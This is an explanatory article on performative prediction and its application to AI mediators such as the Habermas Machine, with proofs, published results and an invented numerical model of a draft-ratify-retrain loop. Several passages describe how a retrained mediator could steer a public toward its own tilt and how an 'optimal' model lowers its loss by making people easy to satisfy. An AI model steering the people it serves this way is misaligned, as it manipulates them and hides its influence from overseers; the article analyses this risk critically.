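# Performative prediction and stability in AI-mediated public value-setting

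## Predictions that change their outcomes, and AI systems that draft public agreements

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that influence the outcomes they describe. This influence is called performativity, and it can arise wherever people can read a forecast and act on it. A published poll may shift votes, and a warning that a bank will fail may start a run that makes it fail. Economists took up the problem in the 1920s. Since 2020 it has also been a branch of machine learning that studies what happens to a predictive model when deploying it changes the data its developers use to build the next version.

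AI-mediated deliberation is a more recent practice in which members of a group write down their views on a public question, an AI system (the mediator) drafts a statement they might all accept, and the members criticise, rate or approve the draft. The text they finally approve is the ratified statement, and a developer can use it to train the next mediator. It is unclear whose opinion this process records. The members supplied the views and approved the statement, but an AI wrote it, and reading it may have changed what they thought.

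### Forecasts that people can read

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, gives two everyday examples of predictions that change their outcomes. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and traffic becomes heavy, so the prediction is self-negating. Election forecasts can work in either direction, because voters who see a poll may move towards the leading party (the bandwagon effect) or the trailing party (the underdog effect). Published findings differ on the strength of both effects, according to Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*.

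Oskar Morgenstern, the economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in 1928 that performativity made economic forecasting impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. He contrasted society with nature, where predicting an eclipse does not affect when it happens. If a forecast of recession has authority and reaches enough people, firms cut orders and households save, which changes the economy the forecaster studied. Revising the forecast to allow for this reaction does not obviously help, because people will react to the revised forecast too.

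Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, replied in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can change them. They asked whether a public prediction could still come true after people had reacted to it. All three concluded that in principle it could, provided that the outcome responds continuously to the prediction, meaning that a tiny change in the published figure never makes the result jump.

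Simon's argument needs only a square on a sheet of paper. Let ŷ be the published forecast of a candidate's vote share and y the share that the candidate then receives, both between 0 and 1. The response function R gives the result that each forecast would cause:

y = R(ŷ)

A forecast ŷ comes true when ŷ = R(ŷ). On a graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the result on the vertical axis, this happens where the curve of R meets the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Vote shares lie between 0 and 1, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal, at R(0) ≥ 0, and ends on or below it, at R(1) ≤ 1. If R is continuous, the intermediate value theorem applied to R(ŷ) − ŷ shows that the curve meets the diagonal at least once. When a forecast covers several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem likewise shows that at least one forecast comes true.

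An invented election shows what such a forecast is like. Suppose that 40% of voters would back a candidate if nobody published a poll, and that voters dislike backing a loser: for every point by which the published figure falls short of 50%, the candidate loses half a point. Then

R(ŷ) = 0.40 + 0.5(ŷ − 0.50)

A pollster who measures private opinion perfectly and publishes 40% will see the candidate receive 35%. If she publishes 35%, the candidate receives 32.5%. Only a forecast of 30% comes true, since 0.40 + 0.5(0.30 − 0.50) = 0.30. With an underdog effect of the same strength, the 0.5 before the bracket becomes −0.5 and the correct forecast is about 43.3%. Neither figure equals the 40% who would have backed the candidate without a poll. Anyone who compared the 30% forecast with the 30% result would see a perfect prediction and no sign that the poll had lowered the candidate's share by ten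 points.

The theorem guarantees an accurate forecast only if the result varies continuously with the forecast. Suppose a candidate's supporters all turn out if the forecast is below 50%, giving the candidate 60%, but grow complacent if it is 50% or above, giving the candidate 40%. Every forecast is then wrong. Even with continuity, more than one forecast can be accurate. A curve that bends can cross the diagonal, where the result equals the forecast, at 20%, 50% and 80%. Each of these forecasts would come true if published, so whoever publishes the forecast can influence which result occurs.

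Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the study of performative prediction in machine learning to a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues. The economists considered a single central forecast of an aggregate figure, whereas a machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person and may be too simple to predict people perfectly even when its predictions are not published. The counterpart of Simon's self-confirming forecast is a performatively stable point, a model that best fits the data its own use produces.

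### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

People who discuss AI mediators usually mean the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after Jürgen Habermas, the German theorist of how communication leads to mutual understanding. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) presented the system in *Science*, with experiments on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

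Groups of up to five participants deliberated for about 15 minutes on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each participant rated their agreement with one side and wrote a short paragraph of opinion. The machine turned the paragraphs into several candidate group statements, the participants ranked these, and a voting rule picked the winner. Participants then wrote critiques of the winning statement. The machine used the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to produce revised statements, which the group ranked. Finally, the participants chose between the first winner and the revised winner, and recorded their own position on the question again. They communicated only with the machine, not with one another.

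*Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the discussion site LessWrong that draws on the study's supplementary materials, describes the two language models in the system. A generative model with 70 billion parameters receives the question and the participants' opinions and writes 16 candidate statements. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters receives the question, one participant's opinion and one candidate, and returns a score for how highly that participant would rank the candidate. The scores give a predicted ranking for each participant. The Schulze method, a rule for counting ranked ballots, then combines the predicted rankings to select a winning statement, which goes to the participants.

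So a draft from the Habermas Machine is a prediction in a fairly literal sense. It is the candidate that the model predicts this group would elect. It is also a public prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense, because the people whose votes it predicts then read it.

A session on compulsory voting in the supplementary materials shows how much a draft can add. The first winning statement mainly opposed compulsion and proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout. No participant had suggested such an investment. The revised statements differed only in small details, and by the end four of the five participants held that the government should not fine people who fail to vote. Human mediators also propose compromises, and a group may be grateful for an idea that none of its members had. But this idea came from the model, and reading the participants' opinions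 would not have revealed it.

### Training on people's reactions

The machine grew out of an earlier system that Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues built at DeepMind from a language model called Chinchilla and described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). Their project involved 3,211 participants in 746 groups, of whom 1,524 contributed training data. The agenda came partly from Chinchilla, which expanded the researchers' 152 seed questions to 3,500. The researchers then removed those likely to draw extremist or discriminatory replies, leaving 2,922.

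The researchers ran the training cycle twice. People wrote opinions, the current model drafted statements from them, and people rated each statement from 1 to 7 for quality and for how much they agreed with it. The researchers then fine-tuned the drafting model, or trained it further, on statements with an average quality rating of 6 or more, and used the agreement ratings to train the reward model. The improved system drafted statements for the next set of participants. The researchers did not filter the fine-tuning text by agreement because they wanted the drafts to keep a variety of stances, and they used the reward model to find one that people were likely to agree with.

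The Habermas Machine kept and extended this design. Its generative model went through three training iterations, each using roughly 5,000 of its own statements with an average quality rating above 5. The best statements from earlier iterations stayed in the training set. The reward model learned from participants' rankings. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the training data came from 2,110 people on a crowd-sourcing platform where those over 65 were underrepresented.

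Developers have a practical reason to keep collecting such data. When the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that the simulated election had the largest effect on how strongly groups endorsed the statements. The election depends on the reward model, a small model that predicted participants' rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger general-purpose model not trained for the task. Tessler and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to fine-tuning on human preferences. The comparison dates from 2024 and may not hold for current models.

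### What the experiments found

Participants preferred the machine's statements to human-written ones in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. That is a modest lead, and the study didn't compare the machine with professional mediators, since the human mediators were untrained people from the same pool as the participants. The machine took seconds, compared with several minutes for the human mediators. Participants also rated its statements as clearer, more informative and less biased.

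Groups were less divided after the mediated sessions than before. A comparison group whose members only read one another's opinions, without a mediator, did not converge. Human mediators brought about roughly as much agreement as the machine did. These comparisons suggest that people move when they work through a common statement, whether a human or a machine wrote it. Michael Henry Tessler, at a public talk reported in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), described the shifts in opinion as small but significant and said that deeply entrenched issues remained largely unaffected.

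The researchers repeated the work in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the demographic profile of the United Kingdom. On certain topics, separate groups shifted their views in the same direction. The groups may have responded alike to the same good arguments, or the mediator they shared may have influenced them all in the same direction. The team tested whether bias in the mediator's statements was associated with changes in participants' beliefs and found no statistical relationship. This is evidence against a strong influence from the mediator in these sessions, but the test could have missed a weaker one, which could still add up if the same system drafted statements for the same public many times.

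To measure whose views the statements reflected, the researchers used text embeddings, which represent passages as lists of numbers so that similar meanings lie close together. For each question, they found the direction that separates the two opposing positions, such as "voting should be compulsory" and "voting should not be compulsory", and located the opinions and group statements along it. The statements usually fell between the opinions that went into them. In the first round, the statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to the number of people who held them. After the critiques, they gave the minority more weight than that. This may be because people who dislike a draft have more to write about it, though the experiments do not establish it. Participants judged the machine's statements better than human ones at presenting the majority position, with no significant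 difference in how far the two included the minority.

Bakker and colleagues also found evidence that individual opinions affect the text. They sometimes left one or two members' opinions out of the drafting without telling anyone, and those members were more likely to dissent from the result. A mediator that wrote much the same statement for every group would not produce that pattern.

There is a separate dispute about whether any of this is deliberation. Tessler himself called the approach "minimally deliberative", and Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that it reduces people to producing and evaluating opinions in private.

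### Public agreement as training text

DeepMind's researchers used people's reactions to train a better mediator, while other developers have used public input to decide how a general-purpose model should behave. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI with a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for an AI chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Anthropic's staff edited the widely supported ones into a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses during training to criticise and revise its own answers. They then trained a model on it. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in various countries about how its models should behave. In response, it changed parts of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how it intends its models to behave.

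In the Anthropic exercise, people voted on statements that other people had written. If a mediator such as the Habermas Machine replaced the open list of proposals, the model would both draft the statements and be trained on the result. The resulting loop has four steps.

1. Draft: the current mediator takes in the participants' opinions and produces a group statement.
2. Reaction: the participants read the statement, criticise it and rate it, and some of them change their minds.
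3. Ratified statement: the participants approve a final text.
4. Retraining: the developer fits the next mediator to data that include the approved text, and that mediator drafts in the following round.

The two DeepMind projects went through a version of this loop two and three times, respectively. Their training text was broader than the ratified statements, since any draft with a high enough quality rating could enter it, but the model still wrote the drafts and the participants selected them. Both teams recruited new people for each round of training data, so any influence the drafts had on one group's opinions did not carry over into the next round. It would carry over if the same public used such a mediator year after year.

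## When retraining settles, and what a stable point guarantees

If a mediator drafts, people ratify and a developer retrains, the cycle could settle on a single mediator, alternate between two forever, or keep drifting. The outcome depends on how much people's responses shift when the mediator changes, and on how precisely those responses determine the next model. Perdomo and colleagues formally defined both quantities in a 2020 paper, with models in mind that predict one fact about each person, such as whether a borrower will default. Applying their framework to a mediator that writes paragraphs requires further assumptions.

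### Loss, risk and the distribution map

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that fix how it behaves, and let z stand for one data point, usually a person's features together with an outcome. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on z. A common choice is the squared gap between the predicted and the actual outcome. For a distribution D of data points, the risk of a model is its average loss:

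Risk(θ, D) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over the data points z in D

Standard machine learning treats D as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues replaced it with a distribution map D(θ), which gives, for each deployed model, the data that arise once the model is in use. For a mediator, D(θ) would contain the opinions, ratings and ratified statements that people produce when mediator θ drafts for them. The performative risk is a model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

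PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The model now appears twice, once as the thing under test and once as a cause of the test data. This leads to two different ideas of a best model. A performatively stable point θₛ is the best fit to the data from its own deployment:

θₛ minimises Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) over all θ

A performatively optimal point θₒ has the lowest loss once its effect on the data counts as well:

θₒ minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ

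If models have no effect on the data, the two coincide. An example adapted from the 2020 paper shows how they can differ. Two equally large groups vote on a measure. When a forecaster predicts 50% support in both groups, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second vote in favour. The forecaster's model has one parameter, θ, and predicts support of 0.5 + θ in the first group and 0.5 − θ in the second. The forecast pulls voters towards it, so actual support is 0.6 + 0.2θ in the first group and 0.4 − 0.2θ in the second. The loss is the squared gap between the prediction and each person's vote, which counts as 1 if in favour and 0 if against.

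In the first group alone, the forecaster observes 60% support and predicts 60%, and support becomes 62%. She retrains and predicts 62%, and support becomes 62.4%. After the next retraining it becomes 62.48%. The process settles at the stable point of 62.5%, where the prediction matches the result and the average loss is 0.2344. The optimal model predicts 66.7%, but actual support is then only 63.3%. Its forecast is wrong by more than three points, yet its average loss is lower, at 0.2333, because individual votes are easier to predict when the overall vote is more lopsided, and this outweighs the error in the forecast.

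Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways of lowering the loss. If φ is the model now in use, the performative risk of a replacement θ is

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the loss on the existing data, and reducing it is learning. The bracket is the change in loss that comes from changing the data, and reducing it is steering. If the forecaster moves from the stable model to the optimal one, her loss on the existing data rises from 0.2344 to 0.2361, so the move is a mistake when judged as learning. The voters' reaction then lowers the loss by 0.0028, which more than offsets the rise. A developer who only refits models to the latest data would never make this move, but one who deployed several versions and kept whichever scored best afterwards could make it without intending to influence anyone.

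### The convergence theorem and its proof

Let G(θ) be the model that best fits the data produced under θ. Repeated retraining then follows the rule

θₖ₊₁ = G(θₖ)

and a stable point is a model for which G(θ) = θ. The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three constants.

- Sensitivity (ε) limits how far the data move when the model changes: W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε‖θ − φ‖. Here ‖θ − φ‖ is the distance between two models' parameters. W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the points of one distribution to turn it into the other.
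- Smoothness (β) limits how strongly a data point affects training. The gradient of the loss, which gives its slope as θ varies, changes by at most β for each unit by which a data point moves.
- Strong convexity (γ) says how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. The gradient grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from that point, so there is one clear minimum.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and repeated retraining reaches it from any starting model θ₀. After k rounds the remaining error satisfies

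‖θₖ − θₛ‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ ‖θ₀ − θₛ‖

The proof compares what happens after two different deployments, θ and φ. Their data differ by at most ε‖θ − φ‖. Take G(φ), the best model for φ's data. Its gradient on those data is zero, because it sits at the bottom of the loss curve. On θ's data its gradient may differ from zero, but smoothness keeps it to at most β times the difference in the data, or εβ‖θ − φ‖. Strong convexity then limits how far G(φ) can lie from the bottom of the new curve, which is G(θ): a gradient of that size can occur only within (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖ of the minimum. Hence

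‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − φ‖

When εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining therefore converges to a single point, θₛ, from any starting model. Retraining leaves θₛ unchanged, so the model's distance from θₛ is also multiplied by at most εβ/γ each round.

For a model that predicts a single number under squared loss, β equals γ, so the condition becomes ε < 1. People's responses can shift with the model's predictions, as long as they shift by less than the predictions did. The speed of convergence depends on εβ/γ. At 0.5, three rounds leave at most an eighth of the initial distance from the stable point, and ten rounds leave at most about a thousandth. At 0.9, it can take 44 rounds to bring that distance below 1% of its initial value. DeepMind's researchers took their mediators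 through two or three rounds, so a loop that is certain to settle could still be far from its stable point when retraining stops.

### What goes wrong without each assumption

Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is missing. Without strong convexity, it can fail even when people barely react. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, let the loss be yθ, and let the outcome be y = εθ, with ε > 0. For any fixed nonzero y, the loss is linear in θ, so its minimum is at one end of the range. If θ starts positive, the outcome is positive and retraining moves θ to −1. The outcome is then negative, so retraining moves θ to 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is, even though there is a stable point at 0.

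Their example without smoothness uses a loss with a kink, where the slope changes abruptly. A small shift in the data can then change the best model a lot, and retraining again alternates between two values.

When the data are too sensitive to the model, retraining can diverge. With squared loss and outcomes y = 1 + εθ, where θ is the current model, each retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. If ε = 0.5, retraining from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and approaches the stable point at 2. If ε = 1, it gives 1, 2, 3, 4, and no stable point exists. If ε = 2, there is a stable point at −1, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7, 15, moving further from it each time. If the data can jump, as when complacent supporters stay at home once a forecast passes 50%, no finite ε bounds their sensitivity and there may be no stable point.

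Much as in Simon's argument about election forecasts, at least one stable point exists if the range of models is closed and bounded, the loss is continuous and convex, and ε is finite. These conditions are weaker than those the theorem requires. But there may be several stable points, and retraining may not reach any of them.

The threshold γ/β describes the worst case, so a loop above it may still settle. Perdomo and colleagues simulated retraining on 18,357 records from a credit-scoring dataset, assuming that applicants would adjust three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could change little and diverged when they could change a lot. A version that takes one small training step per round, instead of refitting completely, also settled when applicants reacted weakly, even though every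 run lay outside the range that the theorem for this method covers.

Developers usually adjust language models instead of training them from scratch, so small steps are closer to what they do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that small-step methods also converge when ε is below γ/β, provided that the developer chooses the step size well. Releasing every small update works well if people react weakly. If they react strongly, the model reaches a stable point in fewer releases when the developer collects more data and trains further between releases.

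A developer also has only a sample of people's responses. For this case, Perdomo and colleagues guarantee only that full retraining ends up near the stable point, and they require ε to be below γ/(2β). The number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in each data point. That is manageable for a few facts about a borrower, but paragraphs of text take hundreds of numbers to represent and would require more participants than any deliberation could recruit.

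### A stable point can be the worst model available

The 2020 paper showed that every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the steepest rate at which the loss changes as a data point moves. If people react weakly to the model, ε is small and a stable point is close to the best model. But L can be large enough to make this bound useless.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a problem in which the only stable point has the highest performative risk of all the models. In its one-dimensional form, the data and the loss are

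z = εθ  and  ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + (γ/2)θ²

The first part of the loss falls when the model and the data are large and have the same sign. The second part is a penalty on large models. Substituting εθ for z gives the performative risk

PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ²

If ε is greater than γ/(2β), the bracket is negative, so the risk is highest at θ = 0, which is also the stable point.

Suppose β and γ are 1, ε is 0.75, and θ ranges from −1 to 1. A developer who starts at θ = 1 has data at 0.75 and a loss of −0.25. The best model on these data is θ = 0.75, which lowers the loss to −0.281, so retraining appears to help. But deploying that model moves the data to 0.5625, and the loss rises to −0.141, which is worse than before retraining. The same thing happens in the next round. θ shrinks by a quarter each time, as the theorem predicts, and approaches the stable point θ = 0, which is the worst point in the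 range. With a wider range of models, the gap between the stable point and the best one can be arbitrarily large.

This happens in the band between γ/(2β) and γ/β, where the theorem guarantees convergence. Miller and colleagues proved that the performative risk is convex below γ/(2β), provided that a compromise between two models produces data on which the loss is no higher, on average, than on a mixture of the data from the two. A developer could then find the optimal model by trying small changes and keeping those that help after deployment. They also found that the risk can be convex even when people react strongly, for some simple distribution maps, including one in which forecasts of a large winning margin discourage voting.

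The optimal model may not be good for the people concerned, because "optimal" refers only to the developer's loss. In the example, the optimal models are at the two ends of the range, where they shift the data most. If a mediator's loss is low when people approve its drafts, the optimal mediator might be one that makes people easy to satisfy. With a stable mediator, at least, refitting to the data it has would not lower the loss further.

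### Accurate forecasts and people's welfare

Accuracy is another possible test, and Juan Perdomo proved in 2025 that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence them. His result concerns accuracy over many forecasts, so it is consistent with the case of the complacent supporters, where every individual forecast is wrong. Suppose a pollster faces a long series of such elections and alternates between forecasts of 49.9% and 50%. The results alternate between 60% and 40% and average 50%, almost the same as her average forecast, although she misses by about ten points each time. Perdomo added that accurate predictions are often undesirable, because accuracy does not measure whether the outcome they help bring about is good.

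*Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, a game in which members of a group each hold some money and decide whether to give up part of it to prevent a shared disaster. If enough people contribute, those who didn't contribute keep all their money, but if too few do, each person risks losing their money. A self-interested person therefore contributes only when the group would otherwise be exactly one contributor short. People decide using a forecaster's published prediction of who will contribute.

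In a group of three that needs two contributors, a forecast that two named people will contribute comes true, because each sees that the group would fail without her. A forecast that nobody will contribute also comes true, because anyone who contributed alone would waste her money. Accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the first forecast.

Retraining makes the bad outcome likely in this game. Suppose everyone trusts the forecast, and each new forecast repeats what people did last time. In a group of 100 that needs 50 contributors, cooperation survives if exactly 50 people contribute at the start. If 60 do, each of them concludes from the next forecast that the group can manage without her, and stops. If 49 do, they stop because they expect the group to fail even with them, while the other 51 each believe that one more contributor is needed. All 51 contribute, which is one more than necessary,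 so nobody contributes in the next round. From then on, the forecaster correctly predicts that nobody will contribute. Góis and colleagues proved that, in a fully connected group whose members trust the forecasts, repeated retraining keeps the group below the threshold with high probability over the initial predictions.

The people in this game are more calculating than real participants in a deliberation, and they react to predictions about named individuals. Góis and colleagues also let trust decline after inaccurate forecasts, and trained a forecaster using information about how people would respond. This forecaster achieved more cooperation but was somewhat less accurate. Steering people with forecasts can therefore help them, but somebody has to decide which outcome to aim for. Góis and colleagues regard deliberately false forecasts as unethical, and point out that ruling these out does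 not settle which forecast to make when either of two would come true.

### Neural networks, and reactions to what they produce

The convergence theorem measures the distance between models by their parameters and requires a loss that is strongly convex in those parameters. Neural networks, including language models, do not meet this requirement. People also never see a model's parameters and react only to its output. Two networks with very different parameters can produce the same text, and readers would respond to both in the same way.

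Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore measured the distance between models by their predictions. The loss then needs to be strongly convex only in the prediction, which squared loss is for any network. The new condition for convergence is

√(Cε) · M/γ < 1

Here γ is the loss's convexity in the predictions and M is its largest gradient. C limits how much larger the average gap between two models can be on the original data than on the data a deployed model produces. If the available networks can only approximate the ideal predictor, the left-hand side doubles, and retraining ends up only near the stable predictor, getting closer as the approximation improves.

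In return, the theorem requires a stricter measure of how far the data move. Mofakhami and colleagues found a case in which, if that movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, retraining alternates between two models for any ε. They instead used the χ² divergence, which compares how probable each data point is under two distributions and is finite only if both allow the same data points. This could be a serious restriction for a mediator. If one version of the mediator introduces a proposal that no group would have ratified under another version, the two versions allow different data points and the theorem does not apply.

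They tested the result on the same credit-scoring task, using a network with one hidden layer of six units. The network was more likely to reject applicants it judged risky, and rejected applicants swapped some of their features for another applicant's. The theory guaranteed convergence only at the two settings with the weakest reactions, and retraining did converge at both. Later runs with 8, 16 and 32 hidden units also settled. These networks produced one number per person, which is very different from a mediator's page of prose.

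Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a related result for generative models, which produce text or images. Bertrand and colleagues proved that a generative model trained partly on its own output settles if that output is a small enough share of the training data. This condition is directly relevant to mediators because a mediator wrote most of the text in the ratified statements.

### Populations that remember earlier models

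The basic framework also assumes that people have no memory, so deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. Opinions rarely work that way, and in 2022 Brown and colleagues extended the theory to populations whose earlier state affects how they respond to a new deployment. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this extension. The extension replaces D(θ) with a transition map Tr(θ, Q), which gives the new data when model θ is deployed to a population whose previous data were Q. Retraining has settled when it reaches a stable pair, in which the population no longer changes under the model and the model is the best fit to that population.

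A simple transition map has a share λ of the population stay as it was in each round while the rest respond fully:

Tr(θ, Q) = λQ + (1 − λ)D(θ)

If λ is 0.8, a fifth of the eventual effect appears after one round and 89% after ten. A researcher who compared opinions before and after a single session would therefore measure a fifth of the mediator's long-run influence.

Brown and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable pair if the loss meets the earlier conditions and the transition map is not too sensitive to the model or to the previous data. The limit on sensitivity to the previous data means that the population's starting opinions matter less with each round. Two publics that began with opposite opinions would end up with the same ones if they had the same sequence of mediators and the same transition map. People's original opinions can affect the result only if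 the transition map includes some lasting pull back towards them, such as interests or experiences that a draft does not alter.

There is little empirical evidence on whether real publics have such a pull. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a full distribution map by deploying a series of models in the world. Doing so would be slow and expensive and could be unethical. Most experiments add an invented reaction to an existing dataset, as the credit-scoring simulations do. The theory specifies which quantities determine whether the loop settles, but nobody can yet supply their values for AI mediators.

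### What the data at a stable point leave open

A developer can check whether a model is stable by collecting data while the model is in use, retraining, and seeing whether the same model comes back. Confirming that it is optimal would require knowing how every other model would perform after deployment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data there give no reason to doubt the model. At a stable point, a mediator would draft statements that people approve, and training on those approvals would produce the same mediator. The statements would match people's opinions, but only the opinions they hold while the mediator is in use.

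A match between forecast and outcome does not show how much the forecast influenced voters. At the stable point, the forecaster predicts 62.5% support in the first group of voters and observes 62.5%. In that example, 60% of the group would have voted in favour under a neutral forecast of 50%. The figures would be the same if support under a neutral forecast were 62.5% and voters ignored forecasts, or if it were 57.5% and voters were twice as easy to sway. The forecaster cannot distinguish these three cases with any amount of data from the stable forecast. She could distinguish them by publishing 50% for a while and observing the result. If voters remember earlier forecasts, however, some of the old influence would remain during the test, and she would mistake it for the voters' own opinion.

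## A small model of the deliberation loop, worked with numbers

A few quantities determine how far a mediator moves the people who ratify its drafts, and a model with a single issue is enough to show how they combine. The model below and its numbers are invented, and some of the numbers are deliberately large to make the effects easy to see.

### Drafting, ratifying and retraining

Positions on the issue run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The public's prior opinion, x*, is what people think before the mediator has influenced them. The mediator drafts a statement with position s. People read it and ratify a statement with position y, somewhere between their own opinion and the draft:

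y = (1 − ε)x* + εs

The draft influence ε is the fraction of the distance to the draft that people move. At 0 they ignore the draft, and at 1 they approve whatever it contains. The developer then trains the next mediator, whose position is

s′ = wy + (1 − w)ν

Here w is the training weight, the share of the next position that comes from the ratified statement. The rest comes from the model tilt ν, the position the mediator leans towards because of its pretraining or the developer's instructions. Both rules closely resemble those in published models of social networks. *Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026) uses the first for a platform whose predictions sway its users, and *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the second for an AI that edits people's posts.

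The second rule is also what repeated retraining produces under squared loss with a penalty. Suppose the developer chooses s′ to minimise

(s′ − y)² + κ(s′ − ν)²

The first term is the squared distance from the ratified statement. The second is a penalty for leaving ν, and κ sets its strength. Developers often add a penalty of this kind when they fine-tune a language model, to keep it close to the model they started from. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so (s′ − y) + κ(s′ − ν) = 0, which gives

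s′ = (y + κν)/(1 + κ)

This is the retraining rule with w = 1/(1 + κ). A training weight of 0.9, for example, corresponds to a penalty of κ = 1/9.

Putting the two rules together gives the whole loop in one line:

s′ = wεs + w(1 − ε)x* + (1 − w)ν

Only the first term depends on the current draft, so each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by wε. For this loss, β = 2 and γ = 2(1 + κ), so wε equals the factor εβ/γ in the convergence theorem. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the remaining error, but in this model the error shrinks by exactly that factor.

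*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) derives almost the same recursion for models that predict many things at once. The main difference is that its penalty pulls predictions towards zero, while the penalty here pulls drafts towards a position on the issue.

### Where the drafts settle

At the stable point s′ = s, and solving for s gives

s = [w(1 − ε)x* + (1 − w)ν]/(1 − wε)

Suppose the public is mildly against a measure, with x* = 0.4, and the mediator leans in favour, with ν = 0.8. People are easily led (ε = 0.8), and the developer relies mostly on what they ratify (w = 0.9). The first mediator drafts at its own tilt, 0.80. People ratify 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the next draft is 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.728. The next two drafts are 0.676 and 0.639, and the drafts eventually settle at 0.543, where people ratify 0.51. A public that was mildly against the measure now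 approves a statement slightly in favour of it, and will do so in every later round.

Each retraining multiplies the draft's distance from the stable point by 0.72. After three retrainings, 37% of the original distance remains. The draft first comes within 0.01 of the stable point after the tenth.

The tilt has only 10% of the weight in each retraining but 36% at the stable point, because most of what the developer treats as the public's view is the mediator's previous draft. The ratified statement has the other 90% of the weight, but four-fifths of it comes from that draft. So 72% of each new draft is recycled from the one before, 18% is the public's prior opinion and 10% is the tilt. The recycled part also came from the public and the tilt, which were added in the same 18 to 10 ratio in every earlier round. In the long run, the whole draft is therefore 64% the public's prior opinion and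 36% the tilt.

In general, the tilt's share of the stable draft is (1 − w)/(1 − wε). The table gives this share for several values of w and ε.

| Draft influence ε | w = 0.99 | w = 0.9 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 12% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 18% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 36% | 83% |
| 0.95 | 17% | 69% | 95% |

If people move only a fifth of the way toward a draft, the loop adds little to the tilt, and the public in the example ratifies 0.41 instead of 0.51. The share rises steeply only when ε is close to 1.

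One objection to these numbers is that a real mediator reads the participants' opinions before it writes. This lowers ε. Suppose each draft is halfway between what the participants have just written (x*) and the position the mediator learned in training. People who move 80% of the way to this draft move only 40% of the way to the trained position. The tilt's share of the trained position falls from 36% to 16%, and people ratify about 0.43. A mediator that pays close attention to the group is therefore safer in this model, even if people trust it just as much.

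The performatively optimal mediator moves the public further from its prior opinion than the stable one does. It drafts at 0.69, and people then ratify 0.64. Moving the draft towards ν reduces the penalty, and because people move most of the way towards the draft, the draft stays fairly close to what they ratify. The total loss falls from 0.0082 at the stable point to 0.0047, and all of that reduction comes from steering the public.

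### Reading the public's opinion from the first few drafts

Data from a stable mediator cannot show how far it has moved people, but drafts that are still changing can. Hardt proved that three successive models are enough to locate the stable point, provided that people's reactions follow the same rule each time. In the example, the draft falls by 0.072 in the first retraining and by 0.0518 in the second. The ratio of the second change to the first is 0.72, which is wε. The stable point is then

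(0.728 − 0.72 × 0.80)/(1 − 0.72) = 0.543

A developer who knows that w is 0.9 can also calculate that ε is 0.72/0.9 = 0.8. The draft contributed 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.64 of the first ratified statement's 0.72. The remaining 0.08 is a fifth of the public's prior opinion, so that opinion must have been 0.40.

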